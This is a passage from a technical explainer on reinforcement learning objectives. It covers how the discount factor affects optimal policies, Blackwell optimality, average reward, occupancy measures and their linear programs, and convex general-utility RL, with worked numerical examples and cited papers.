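With the simplest reward, raising γ from 0.99 to 1 cut the running time of DDQN's best policy at n = 300 from 8.6 to 6.0 evaluations per bit. A policy derived from theory needed 6.3. Scaling the rewards down gave a similar pattern on most puzzle sizes. With a third reward design, which added a constant penalty to every step, the same change raised the running time from 5.99 to 6.28. PPO gained little from a higher γ under either reward design tested with it. A longer horizon therefore helped only when the algorithm could still learn effectively.

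### When γ changes the best policy

In state X of the two-state example, stopping gives a reward of 1 immediately, and going leads to a reward of 2 one step later, which is worth 2γ in X. Going is therefore better only if γ is above 0.5, so changing γ can change the best policy even when the environment stays the same. At γ = 0.4, for instance, (go, stop) has a value of only 0.8 in X, and (stop, stop) is the best policy. With equal start probabilities, J is 1 + γ for (go, stop) and 1.5 for (stop, stop).

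As γ rises, the best choice can also switch back. Suppose option A pays 4 now and 10 two steps later, while option B pays 13 one step later. The difference in their returns is

4 − 13γ + 10γ² = 10(γ − 0.5)(γ − 0.8)

Option A is better when γ is below 0.5, B is better between 0.5 and 0.8, and A is better again above 0.8. An engineer who tried only 0.4 and 0.9 would find A better both times and might wrongly conclude that γ doesn't affect which option is better.

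### Blackwell optimality

As γ approaches 1, the optimal policy eventually stops switching. In 1962 the statistician David Blackwell proved that every MDP with finitely many states and actions has a policy that is optimal for all γ sufficiently close to 1. Such a policy is called Blackwell optimal. In the two-state example it is (go, stop).

Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, outline a proof.

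1. For a fixed policy, the Bellman equations are linear equations in V whose coefficients depend on γ. Solving them gives each V(s) as a ratio of two polynomials in γ.
2. The difference between two policies' values in a state is also such a ratio. It is either zero for every γ or zero at only finitely many points.
3. There are finitely many deterministic policies and states, so there is a last point below 1 at which any two values cross.
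4. Beyond that point no two policies change order in any state, so a policy that is optimal there remains optimal all the way up to 1.

Grand-Clément and Petrik define the Blackwell discount factor as a threshold above which every optimal policy for the discounted problem is also Blackwell optimal. The condition must hold for every optimal policy, not just one that stays optimal, because a solver might return a different policy that ties with it. In the two-state example, stopping and going in X are equally good at γ = 0.5, so a solver could return either, but only going remains optimal for higher γ.

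A designer who cares about the long run could use the threshold to choose γ, but small details of the problem can change it. If the reward for stopping in Y were 1.01 instead of 2, the threshold would be 1/1.01, or about 0.990, and with a reward of 1.001 it would be about 0.999. A learning agent does not know the rewards this precisely in advance.

No bound on the threshold can therefore hold for arbitrary rewards. In *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026) assume whole-number rewards of limited size and transition probabilities with a common denominator. They study two-player games, of which MDPs are the one-player case, and obtain tighter bounds than earlier work by comparing only policies that differ in a single state. But they also cite constructions with n states in which the required horizon 1/(1−γ) grows like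 2^(n/3), which is about a million for n = 60.

The threshold can be much lower in ordinary problems. Dewanto and Gallagher found one of about 0.83 in a grid-navigation task. But within one family of environments, the threshold varied with the number of states and with a constant in the reward function, so a value measured on one problem may not hold for another. Setting γ extremely close to 1 to be safe makes standard solution methods slower, because their running time grows with 1/(1−γ). In the grid task, higher values of γ slowed learning, while values that were too low led to worse policies.

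### The average reward as a limit

In a continuing task, a natural alternative to discounting is the long-run average reward per step:

g(s) = lim (1/T) E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T₋₁ | s₀ = s] as T → ∞

The weights (1−γ)γᵗ add up to 1, so (1−γ)V(s) is a weighted average of the expected rewards at each step. As γ approaches 1, the weights spread more evenly over a longer stretch of time, and (1−γ)V(s) tends to g(s).

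A loop through three states, taken from Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*, shows how quickly this happens. The agent moves from A to B to C and back to A, and receives a reward of 3 each time it leaves A. Its average reward is 1. At γ = 0.8 the values of A, B and C are 6.15, 3.93 and 4.92, which become 1.23, 0.79 and 0.98 when multiplied by 1−γ. At γ = 0.99 the same calculation gives 1.01, 0.99 and 1.00. More precisely,

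V(s) = g/(1−γ) + h(s) + an error that vanishes as γ → 1

where h(s) measures the lasting advantage or disadvantage of starting in s. Here h is 1 for A, −1 for B and 0 for C. A good start is worth a fixed amount, while the first term grows without limit.

The average reward g does not depend on the start state only if the agent ends up in the same part of the environment wherever it begins. A recurrent class is a set of states that the agent never leaves once inside and all of which it keeps revisiting. If a policy produces just one recurrent class, its average reward is the same from every start state, because the finite time the agent takes to reach the class does not affect the average. An MDP is called unichain if every policy produces just one recurrent class. Checking whether an MDP is unichain is NP-hard, even when the MDP is fully known.

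If the agent earns 1 per step in one room and 2 per step in another, with no door between them, its average reward depends on the room it starts in, and averaging over ρ matters as much as it did for J. With a two-way door between the rooms, the best achievable average no longer depends on the start, because the agent can always walk to the better room, but the average of a policy that never uses the door still does.

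The average reward as it stands is useless for episodic tasks. The terminal state gives zero reward forever, so all four policies in the two-state example have an average reward of 0. Only (go, stop) is Blackwell optimal, because Blackwell optimality also depends on rewards that don't affect the average.

Dewanto and Gallagher remedy this by replacing the terminal state with a reset state, from which the agent takes one step to a new start state drawn from ρ. With equal start probabilities, (go, stop) then collects a reward of 2 per episode in an average of 2.5 steps, or 0.8 per step, while (stop, stop) collects 1.5 in 2 steps, or 0.75 per step. This ranking depends on how long a reset takes, because the average reward is measured per step, whereas J is measured per episode. If the next episode began without the extra step, the average rewards per step would be 1.33 and 1.5, and stopping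 in X would be better.

### A single reward at the end

Many tasks have only one reward, 1 if the agent succeeds and 0 if it fails. Their designers often want to maximize the probability of success. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026) prove in *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* that whether discounting conflicts with this goal depends on when episodes end.

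If every episode lasts exactly H steps, the reward always has the same weight and

J = γᴴ × P(success)

Discounting then multiplies every policy's score by the same number, so the ranking of policies stays as it was. If an episode can end earlier, at a random time T, the objective becomes

J = E[γᵀ × 1[success]]

and an early success counts for more than a late one. Suppose one policy succeeds 90% of the time after 100 steps, while another succeeds 50% of the time after 10 steps. At γ = 0.99 their scores are 0.33 and 0.45, so the objective favours the policy that fails half the time. This may be what the designer wants if the agent really does face a 1% risk of interruption on every step. Otherwise it is a side effect of γ.

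Adalat and colleagues also bound the side effect. If no episode lasts longer than H steps, γᵀ lies between γᴴ and 1, so

γᴴ × P(success) ≤ J ≤ P(success)

The gap between J and the success probability is therefore at most 1 − γᴴ. Choosing γ ≥ (1−ξ)^(1/H) keeps it within ξ for every policy. For a gap of at most 5% and episodes of up to 100 steps, γ must be about 0.9995 or higher to satisfy this condition. At the common setting of γ = 0.99, the gap could be as large as 63% for episodes of that length.

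If J is at most ξ below the success probability for any policy, the policy with the highest J has a success probability within ξ of the best possible. Setting γ = 1 makes J equal to the success probability, and J remains finite because the episodes end.

### Choosing γ for the sake of learning

According to Dewanto and Gallagher, researchers commonly train agents on discounted returns but report undiscounted totals. Treating γ as an adjustable setting makes sense if a value other than the one in the real objective leads to better policies in the time available.

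One argument for a lower γ is that it acts as a regulariser, keeping a learning algorithm from fitting noise in its data. An agent with little experience has poor estimates of where its actions lead, and the errors accumulate when it chains many estimates. A lower γ shortens the horizon, which limits the length of the chain. The drawback is bias, although this may be zero in a small problem. In the two-state example, lowering γ from 0.9 to 0.6 leaves the best policy unchanged, but lowering it to 0.4 makes the agent stop in X, which reduces J from 1.9 to 1.5, evaluated at γ = 0.9.

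Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, studied this effect in algorithms that estimate the value of a fixed policy. A lower γ helped most when data were limited and covered the states evenly, and when the process that generated the data was slow to move away from where it started. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, analysed agents that learn from a fixed dataset. Their bound on the agent's loss has one term for errors due to the data, which shrinks as γ falls, and another for the bias, which grows. A dataset that is small or covers the relevant states poorly makes the first term larger, which favours a lower γ.

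Hu and colleagues also show that using a lower γ is equivalent to a kind of pessimism about the learned model. The random-ending interpretation helps explain why. If rewards are positive, assuming that the episode might end at any moment means assuming a worse future than the data suggest.

These results do not justify lowering γ everywhere. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, where the agents could generate plenty of data, DDQN often did better with a higher γ. Wang and colleagues cite 2024 work by Rathnam and others, which found that lowering γ by the same amount in all states can introduce uneven and undesirable assumptions about the transitions.

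Reward centering makes it easier to use a high γ instead. As γ approaches 1, the term g/(1−γ) makes all values very large, although it is the same in every state and does not affect which action is best. A learning algorithm has to estimate this large constant accurately before it can detect the small differences between actions. Naik and colleagues remove the constant by subtracting a running estimate of the average reward from each reward.

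They tested this on a queueing problem in which the agent accepts or rejects jobs of different priorities. At γ = 0.999, the values learned by standard Q-learning had a typical size of 1,434, compared with 0.51 after centering. Over 50 runs, standard Q-learning performed worse as γ approached 1, but the centered version did not. Adding a constant between −8 and 8 to all rewards slowed or sped up standard learning considerably but made little difference with centering. Results were similar on three other continuing problems, some of which used neural networks.

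In a continuing task, subtracting a constant c from every reward lowers all values by c/(1−γ) and does not change the ranking of policies. Naik and colleagues warn that this does not hold for episodic tasks, where a policy can affect how many rewards it receives. If we subtract 1 from each reward in the two-state example, stopping in X is worth 0, while going and then stopping is worth −1 + 0.9 × 1 = −0.1, so the best policy changes from going to stopping.

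Another approach is to give each state its own γ. Pitis, like Bowling and colleagues, allows this as a description of preferences, but Wang and colleagues use it as a learning aid. Their method, AdaGamma, trains a small neural network to choose a discount between 0.9 and 0.999 for each state. It adjusts γ(s) so that r + γ(s)V(s′) matches a return measured over several steps with a separate reference discount. If the network is instead trained to minimise the error r + γ(s)V(s′) − V(s), it can reduce the error by giving V(s′) less weight. In one test, the discounts trained this way ended up nearly the same in every state, at about 0.91.

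Wang and colleagues added AdaGamma to soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for continuous actions, and compared it with SAC at a fixed γ of 0.99 in simulated control tasks. The average score rose from 5,371 to 6,908 for a humanoid and from 3,101 to 4,130 for a four-legged robot. The difference for the four-legged robot is uncertain because the standard deviations were 748 and 1,155 over only five runs. A fixed γ equal to the average of the learned discounts did worse than AdaGamma, so the gain did not come only from a better fixed value.

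They also ran a four-week trial with about a million users of a logistics platform, where the agent decided which coupons to offer. AdaGamma produced significantly more orders per user than standard SAC, with almost the same total spending on coupons. The evidence is promising, but it comes from one team, and their convergence proofs cover only a small tabular setting in which the discount factors are already fixed.

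### Other discount curves

All of these methods multiply the weight of a reward by some γ for each further step. Human and animal behaviour often fits a hyperbolic curve better, with weight d(t) = 1/(1 + kt) for a reward t steps away. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) illustrates the consequences with a choice between $1 at time t and $1.10 one step later.

With exponential discounting, an agent choosing between $1 after t steps and $1.10 one step later compares γᵗ with 1.1γᵗ⁺¹. The factor γᵗ cancels, so the agent makes the same choice for every t. With hyperbolic discounting and k = 1, the agent takes the $1 if it is available now, because $1.10 on the next step is worth only $0.55. If the $1 is 365 steps away, the weights are 1/366 and 1/367, and the agent prefers to wait for the $1.10. The preference reverses at t = 9. If the agent reapplies the same curve at every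 step, it will therefore plan to wait for the $1.10 but switch to the $1 as the date approaches.

Only exponential discounting avoids this for all such choices. The agent never changes its mind only if the ratio d(t+1)/d(t) is the same constant γ for every t. Since d(0) = 1, this gives d(1) = γ, d(2) = γ², and so on.

Hyperbolic discounting can nevertheless arise from a reasonable belief. Suppose the agent faces a constant but unknown chance of ending at each step, and considers every survival probability γ between 0 and 1 equally likely. The probability of surviving t steps is then the average of γᵗ, which is 1/(1 + t), the hyperbolic curve with k = 1. This agent has no reason to change its plan. Each step it survives is evidence that the risk is low, so after nine steps it puts the chance of surviving the next one at 10/11, up from 1/2 at the start. The inconsistency arises when an agent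 restarts the curve at t = 0 and discards this evidence.

An agent can likewise follow any other discount curve consistently if it measures time from a fixed starting point, but its policy must then depend on time as well as state. Moghimi and colleagues compute such policies by working backwards from a known final step. They report better results on Atari games than an earlier hyperbolic discounting method whose policy ignored time. Without a final step, the one-step ratio of the hyperbolic curve approaches 1, and the contraction argument no longer applies. In that case, they follow the chosen curve up to a planning horizon and then switch to exponential discounting.

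## How can the objective be written in terms of how often states are visited?

J(π) is the average of the values V(s) over the start distribution. We can also compute it without V(s), by counting how often the agent takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. We then multiply each count by the reward for that state and action, and add up the results.

### From a sum over time to a sum over states

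Let r(s,a) be the expected reward for taking action a in state s, averaged over the possible next states. The expected reward at step t is the sum of these rewards, each weighted by the probability that the agent is in that state and takes that action at step t. J is therefore a double sum, and we can swap the order of summation:

J(π) = Σₜ γᵗ Σₛ,ₐ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a) r(s,a) = Σₛ,ₐ r(s,a) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

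The swap is safe because, with bounded rewards and γ below 1, the terms shrink fast enough that their order does not affect the total. The inner sum on the right does not involve the rewards. It is the occupancy measure,

μ(s,a) = Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

and the objective becomes

J(π) = Σₛ,ₐ μ(s,a) r(s,a)

If the episode has a 1−γ chance of ending after each step, μ(s,a) is the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s before the end.

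In the two-state example with equal start probabilities, half of the episodes begin in X, so the policy (go, stop) has μ(X,go) = 0.5. The agent is in Y at step 0 in half of the episodes and at step 1 in the other half, so μ(Y,stop) = 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.95. Only stopping in Y earns a reward under this policy, so J = 0.95 × 2 = 1.9, as before.

The weights 1, γ, γ², … sum to 10 at γ = 0.9, but these two entries sum to only 1.45. The other 8.55 belongs to the zero-reward state that follows the end of an episode, so leaving it out does not change J.

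Many authors multiply μ by 1−γ, which turns it into a probability distribution, d. In the example, d is 0.05 for going in X, 0.095 for stopping in Y and 0.855 for the ended state. These are the probabilities of finding the agent in each place if we look at a random step t, chosen with probability (1−γ)γᵗ. Yang (2023), in *A General Perspective on Objectives of Reinforcement Learning*, uses this convention and restores the missing factor in the objective:

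J(π) = 1/(1−γ) × Σₛ,ₐ d(s,a) r(s,a)

*Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) instead includes the factor 1−γ in J itself, which would make J 0.19 in the example. Both conventions rank policies the same way, but a reader who mixes them up will get J wrong by a factor of 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99.

Matrix notation shows how the sum over visits is related to the average over start states. Let P_π be the matrix of transition probabilities between states under π, r_π the list of expected rewards in each state, and I the identity matrix. Then

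J(π) = ρᵀ (I − γP_π)⁻¹ r_π

The product of the last two factors is V, the list of values, which is (1.8, 2) in the example. Weighting these values by ρ gives 0.5 × 1.8 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.9. The product of the first two factors is the list of discounted visits to each state, (0.5, 0.95). Weighting these visits by the rewards also gives 0.5 × 0 + 0.95 × 2 = 1.9.

### Which visit counts are possible?

An agent cannot spend all its time in the best state if it has no way to get there. To find out which counts are possible, add up μ(s′,a) over the actions in a state s′. The visit at step 0 contributes ρ(s′). To be in s′ at any later step t+1, the agent must have been in some state s at step t, taken some action a, and moved to s′, which has probability P(s′|s,a). Each such visit carries one more factor of γ than the visit before it. Therefore

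Σₐ μ(s′,a) = ρ(s′) + γ Σₛ,ₐ P(s′|s,a) μ(s,a)

The flow constraints require the discounted visits to each state to equal its start probability plus γ times the inflow from all states. For Y in the example, 0.95 = 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5. The ended state receives inflow from Y and from itself, so 8.55 = 0.9 × (0.95 + 8.55).

Conversely, any nonnegative numbers that satisfy the flow constraints are the occupancy measure of some policy, which we find by division:

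π(a|s) = μ(s,a) / Σ_b μ(s,b)

If the denominator is zero, the agent never visits s, and the policy can do anything there. To check that this policy produces μ, let m(s) be the total of μ over the actions in s. Replacing μ(s,a) with m(s)π(a|s) turns the flow constraints into n linear equations for the n unknowns m(s). These equations have exactly one solution when γ is below 1. The visits under π also satisfy them, so the visits equal m. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, a 2026 survey, notes that policies and occupancy measures correspond one to one on the states that the agent can reach from the start distribution.

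The derivation of the flow constraints did not assume that the policy is stationary, meaning that it depends only on the current state. The occupancy measure of a policy with memory therefore satisfies the constraints too. Dividing as above gives a stationary policy with the same occupancy measure and the same J, which also shows that memory cannot improve J.

The stationary policy can still have different values from the original. Suppose the agent always goes in X, and in Y it stops if the episode began in X but goes if the episode began in Y. Then μ(Y,stop) = 0.45 and μ(Y,go) = 0.5, so the stationary policy stops in Y with probability 0.45/0.95, or about 0.47. Both policies have J = 0.9, but the policy with memory earns 1.8 from X and nothing from Y, while the stationary policy earns 0.85 from X and 0.95 from Y. J is the same because it depends only on the occupancy measure, which does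 not separate visits by the state where the episode began.

### Why the corners are deterministic policies

The flow constraints are linear, so the possible occupancy measures form a polytope, a region with flat faces and corners. In the two-state example, μ(X,go) can be anything from 0 to 0.5, and μ(Y,stop) can be anything from 0 to 0.5 + 0.9μ(X,go). These two values determine the other two entries. The region is a quadrilateral whose four corners correspond to the four deterministic policies.

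| Policy | μ(X,stop) | μ(X,go) | μ(Y,stop) | μ(Y,go) | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (stop, stop) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| (go, stop) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0 | 1.9 |
| (stop, go) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (go, go) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.95 | 0 |

This holds in general because n states give n flow constraints, and by a standard result in linear programming, a corner then has at most n positive entries. Every state the agent visits needs at least one positive entry. If the agent visits all n states, each has exactly one, so the agent never chooses at random. If it never visits some states, the same argument works with those states and their constraints left out.

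J is a linear function of μ, and a linear function on a polytope reaches its maximum at a corner. Some deterministic policy therefore maximizes J.

The example also shows why J is not concave in π, even though it is linear in μ. The policies (stop, go) and (go, stop) have J = 0.5 and J = 1.9, which average 1.2. If we average the policies state by state, the agent chooses each action with probability 0.5 in both X and Y, and J is only 0.975. If we average their occupancy measures instead, J is 1.2. An agent can achieve this by tossing a fair coin before the episode to choose one of the two policies, then following it throughout. The stationary policy with the same occupancy measure stops in Y with probability 0.66, because (go, stop) accounts for 0.95 of every 1.45 discounted visits to Y.

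Grand-Clément gives a starker example, in which the average of two optimal policies is not optimal. The agent starts at a fork, and either branch leads to the goal if the agent then takes the correct action for that branch. One policy goes left and the other goes right. Each takes the correct action on its own branch but would take the wrong one on the other. Averaging their action probabilities in each state gives a policy that reaches the goal only half the time.

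A problem has hidden convexity if a change of variables makes it convex, as the change from π to μ does here.

### Two linear programs

Since J and the flow constraints are both linear in μ, finding the best policy is a linear program, a problem that standard software can solve. The occupancy program is:

- maximise Σₛ,ₐ μ(s,a) r(s,a)
- subject to the flow constraints and μ(s,a) ≥ 0 for all s and a.

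Every linear program has a partner, called its dual. Here the dual has one variable V(s) per state:

- minimise Σₛ ρ(s) V(s)
- subject to V(s) ≥ r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) for all s and a.

The constraints require V(s) to be at least as large as the return from any action, using V as the value of the next state. Any V that satisfies them is at least as large as the best achievable value in every state, so minimising V gives the best achievable values. In the two-state example, the constraints reduce to V(Y) ≥ 2, V(X) ≥ 1 and V(X) ≥ 0.9V(Y). The smallest solution is V(X) = 1.8 and V(Y) = 2, with a weighted sum of 1.9.

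We can see why the two answers agree by multiplying each constraint on V by μ(s,a) and adding them all up. After we collect the terms for each state,

Σₛ,ₐ μ(s,a) r(s,a) ≤ Σₛ V(s) [Σₐ μ(s,a) − γ × inflow to s] = Σₛ ρ(s) V(s)

The last step uses the flow constraints. So no policy's J can exceed the weighted sum for any allowed V, and the two are equal at the optimum.

The start distribution ρ appears in the objective of the value program, where it only sets the weight on each state. The optimal values are the smallest the constraints allow in every state at once, so any positive weights give the same solution. In the occupancy program, ρ appears in the constraints, so changing it changes which occupancies are possible.

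Zero weights can let the value program accept wrong state values. If every episode began in Y, only V(Y) would count in the weighted sum, and V(X) = 50 would be as good a solution as V(X) = 1.8. This is harmless here because the agent never reaches X, but Grand-Clément gives an example where it does harm. With γ = 0.5, the agent always starts in a state with two exits, one leading to a state worth 1 and the other to a state worth 0.5. The best return is 0.5. Raising the estimate for the poorer state from 0.5 to 1 violates no constraint and leaves the weighted sum unchanged. Both exits then look equally good, but an agent that takes the wrong one gets a return of only 0.25. Grand-Clément avoids this by giving every state a weight of 1 instead of ρ(s).

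The policy recovered from an optimal μ always maximises J, although its actions in unvisited states are arbitrary. Grand-Clément knows of no linear program whose variables are the policy's action probabilities.

### Adding a penalty to each visit

When several policies share the highest J, the occupancy program has several solutions. A curved term in the objective can single out one of them. Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, study the objective

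Σₛ,ₐ d(s,a) r(s,a) − τ Σₛ d(s) KL(π(·|s) ‖ π_ref(·|s))

Here d(s) is the sum of d(s,a) over actions, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's action probabilities in s are from those of a reference policy. The temperature τ scales the penalty. For any τ above zero, exactly one policy is optimal, and it is the same for every start distribution.

This objective is not linear in d, because π is a ratio of entries of d. It still splits into values for each state. The agent incurs the penalty on each visit, and its size depends only on what the policy does in that state, so a modified Bellman equation applies.

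Jhaveri and colleagues also study what happens as τ falls to zero. With finitely many states and actions, the occupancy measures converge to the one with the smallest penalty among those that maximise J. In continuous problems, even if the occupancy measures converged, the policies might not, because a policy consists of conditional probabilities, which can keep changing while the joint distribution converges. They therefore compute action values at one temperature and choose actions at a higher one, with the ratio of the higher to the lower growing without limit as both fall. Under some conditions, the policies then converge. If the reference policy is uniform, the limiting policy chooses uniformly among all the optimal actions.

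### When the value of a visit depends on the other visits

Some goals concern the overall pattern of visits. *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (Hazan, Kakade and colleagues, 2018) considers an agent that has no reward and should visit all states as evenly as possible. The agent maximises the entropy of the state distribution, −Σₛ d(s) log d(s). In imitation learning, the agent should match an expert's occupancy measure d_E, for example by minimising Σ(d − d_E)². Matching it is useful even if nobody knows the expert's reward function, because two policies with the same occupancy measure have the same J for every reward function.

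Researchers call such problems convex reinforcement learning, or concave-utility reinforcement learning when the goal is to maximise. The term "general utility" covers any function of the occupancy measure. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the problem for a family of utility functions indexed by a parameter.

A three-state layout shows what changes. An agent starts in a hallway and enters room A or room B, where it stays forever. *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (Santos, Sardinha and Melo, 2024) uses this layout for a similar purpose. At γ = 0.9, the hallway has d = 0.1 and the two rooms together have 0.9. The entropy of d is 0.33 if the agent always enters the same room and 0.95 if it chooses by tossing a fair coin.

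No fixed reward function expresses this goal, because every reward function has an optimal deterministic policy, and here both deterministic policies are worse than the coin toss. Zahavy and colleagues use this argument to prove that a fixed reward cannot reproduce every convex objective. Preferring the coin toss also violates the independence axiom.

The objective does not split into values for each state either. Suppose half of the episodes begin in the hallway and half in room A. Room A then has d = 0.5 even if the agent never enters it from the hallway, while room B can have at most 0.45. The agent should now always choose B, so the best action in the hallway has changed because of episodes that never pass through it. This cannot happen with an ordinary reward, since ρ does not appear in the Bellman equation.

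### Solving these problems with changing rewards

The occupancy measures form the same polytope, so maximising a concave function over them is a convex problem. A standard solver can solve it if the environment is small and known. Hazan and colleagues also prove that the entropy is not always concave in π.

Their method for larger problems replaces the curved objective F with a linear one near the current occupancy measure. The slope of F with respect to d(s) then acts as a reward. For entropy, the slope is −log d(s) − 1, so rarely visited states have the highest rewards. The algorithm repeats four steps:

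1. Estimate the state distribution d of the current policy.
2. Set the reward in each state to the slope of F at d.
3. Use an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm to find a good policy for that reward.
4. Add this policy to a mixture with a small weight, and scale down the weights of the earlier policies.

At the start of an episode, the agent draws one policy from the mixture and keeps it until the end. In the hallway example, an agent that has always chosen A finds a high reward in B. Once it has chosen B often enough, A has the higher reward. Each policy in the mixture may enter only one room, but the mixture as a whole splits its visits almost evenly between the two. For a smooth objective, getting within ε of the best score takes on the order of (1/ε) log(1/ε) rounds, regardless of the number of states. Entropy becomes infinitely steep as d(s) approaches zero, so Hazan and colleagues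 first smooth it, but the number of rounds then grows with the number of states.

Zahavy and colleagues describe the same process as a game. One player chooses a cost for each state and action, and the other runs an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm to minimize those costs. The average of the resulting policies converges to a solution, but only because the costs keep changing during learning. If the cost player always uses the slope of the objective at the average of the past occupancy measures, the game becomes very similar to Hazan and colleagues' algorithm. Other choices reproduce known methods for imitation and for learning diverse skills. When the objective is the squared distance to an expert's occupancy measure, the cost is 2(d − d_E), which penalizes visits the agent makes more often than the expert and rewards those it makes less often.

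An agent with an ordinary reward can estimate J by averaging returns and never needs to know μ. With a nonlinear objective, it has to estimate μ itself, which has one entry for every state and action. Lin, Magd and Vaswani (2026), in *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, make this manageable when the transition probabilities have the form

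P(s′|s,a) = φ(s,a)ᵀ M ψ(s′)

The agent knows the short lists of features φ and ψ and has to learn the matrix M. Averaging both sides over the agent's current state and action gives the distribution of the next state, so M and the average of φ are enough to compute the probability of every next state, including states the agent has not yet seen.

Their algorithm also adds a bonus for poorly explored parts of the environment. If it collects fresh trajectories in every round, it needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ trajectories to get within ε of the best score. Reusing old trajectories reduces this to the order of 1/ε², apart from an error that depends on the class of policies, so halving ε takes 4 times as many trajectories instead of 16. Ordinary reinforcement learning with comparable features has the same rates. Lin and colleagues also prove the first such guarantee for linear MDPs, in which ψ is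 unknown.

### Judging the agent on a few trajectories

All these objectives apply F to the occupancy measure averaged over infinitely many trajectories. In the hallway example, this average has an entropy of 0.95 under the coin toss, although each trajectory visits only one room and has an entropy of 0.33. If we pool two trajectories before computing the entropy, its expected value is 0.64, and with ten it is 0.90.

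*Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* (Mutti, De Santi and colleagues, 2022) argues that often only a small number of trajectories matter. An investor runs a trading strategy once, and engineers may judge a robot on a single episode after training it in simulation. Let d̂ be the visit frequencies in the trajectories that occur. The designer cares about E[F(d̂)], while the usual algorithms optimise F(E[d̂]). The two are equal when F is linear, as it is for J, but they generally differ for exploration, imitation and risk-averse objectives.

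Mutti and colleagues bound the loss from optimising the wrong objective. With n trajectories of length T and S states, the loss is at most on the order of LT√(S/n), where L measures how steeply F can change. The loss in a particular problem may be much smaller. They also suggested that the difference between the two objectives would fade for infinitely long trajectories. Santos and colleagues show that it persists with discounting, because the early steps keep their weight however long the trajectory is. For strongly convex objectives, the gap is at least proportional to the variance of the visit frequencies divided by the number of trajectories.

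Memory becomes useful again when the objective is computed from a single trajectory instead of an average over trajectories. Suppose an agent leaves a hub for one of two rooms, returns, and leaves once more, and all four steps have equal weight. If it tosses a coin each time, it enters the same room twice in half of the episodes, and the expected entropy of its state visits is 0.87. If it remembers its first choice and picks the other room, the entropy is always 1.04. Both policies have the same average occupancy measure, whose entropy is 1.04. Mutti, De Santi and Restelli (2022), in *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration*, prove that there is always a deterministic policy with memory that maximizes the expected entropy of a single trajectory, and that finding one is NP-hard.

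*Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning* (Santos, Sardinha and Melo, 2025) gives a short proof of hardness using the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of a given set of whole numbers add up to a target. The agent passes through one state per number and decides whether to include it, and the objective is the squared distance between the total and the target. If the numbers are 3 and 5 and the target is 4, including each number with probability ½ gives an average total of 4, so the squared distance between the average total and the target is zero. But the possible totals are 0, 3, 5 and 8, so every trajectory misses the target. Randomising makes the averaged problem easy, but it doesn't help when the agent has only one attempt.

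Since F(d̂) assigns a utility to each history, enlarging the state again turns the single-trajectory objective into an ordinary reward problem. Santos and colleagues add the discounted visit counts so far to the state and give a single cost at the end, equal to F of the final counts. The number of such states grows very quickly with the length of the trajectory, so they do not compute a complete policy. Instead, their agent chooses each action with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible continuations from the current state.

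They compared this agent with a random one and with the optimal policy for the averaged occupancy measure, over 10 runs in each of several small environments. Lower scores are better.

| Task and environment | Random | Optimal for the average | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration, FrozenLake | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Exploration, Taxi | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Exploration, mountain car | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
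| Imitation, FrozenLake | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Imitation, Taxi | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Imitation, mountain car | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.04 |

In the exploration tasks, the policy optimal for the average was only slightly better than random behaviour. Tree search did better in every case except imitation in Taxi, where the two tied. But it ran 4,000 simulations before every action and needs a simulator of the environment. Its table of visit counts also becomes impractical when there are many states and actions.

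## Does a high average over start states mean a high value in every state?

In the two-state example, (go, stop) has the highest J and also the highest value in each state. In every finite problem where the agent may use any policy, some policy has the highest value in every state, and any policy that maximises J matches it in every state where an episode can begin. This guarantee does not cover states the agent never visits. It is also weaker for a policy that only comes close to the maximum J, which is usually the most that training achieves.

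### One policy that is best everywhere

In an MDP with finitely many states and actions and γ below 1, some stationary deterministic policy has at least as high a value in every state as any other policy, including policies with memory. Grand-Clément proves this with the Bellman optimality operator B, which value iteration applies repeatedly.

1. B is a contraction, so exactly one list of values, V\*, stays the same when B is applied to it.
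2. In each state, pick an action that attains the maximum in (BV\*)(s), and let π\* be the policy that always takes these actions. V\* then solves the Bellman equation for π\*. That equation has only one solution, so V\* is the value of π\*.
3. Now take any other policy. Let it act for one step from s, and then end the episode with a final payment of V\*(s′). The expected total is at most V\*(s), because V\*(s) is already the maximum over all actions. Repeating the argument for H steps gives

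E[r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᴴ⁻¹r_H₋₁ + γᴴV\*(s_H) | s₀ = s] ≤ V\*(s)

As H grows, the final payment shrinks to nothing, and the left-hand side becomes the value of the other policy in s.

In the two-state example, the actions that attain the maxima are "stop" in Y and "go" in X.

The proof works because the agent can choose the best action in one state without lowering the value of any other state. A restricted policy class, such as the policies a small neural network can represent, may not allow this. If two actions tie for best in a state, more than one policy is uniformly optimal, but these policies all have the same value function.

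For any policy π with values V, the distance from the highest possible J is

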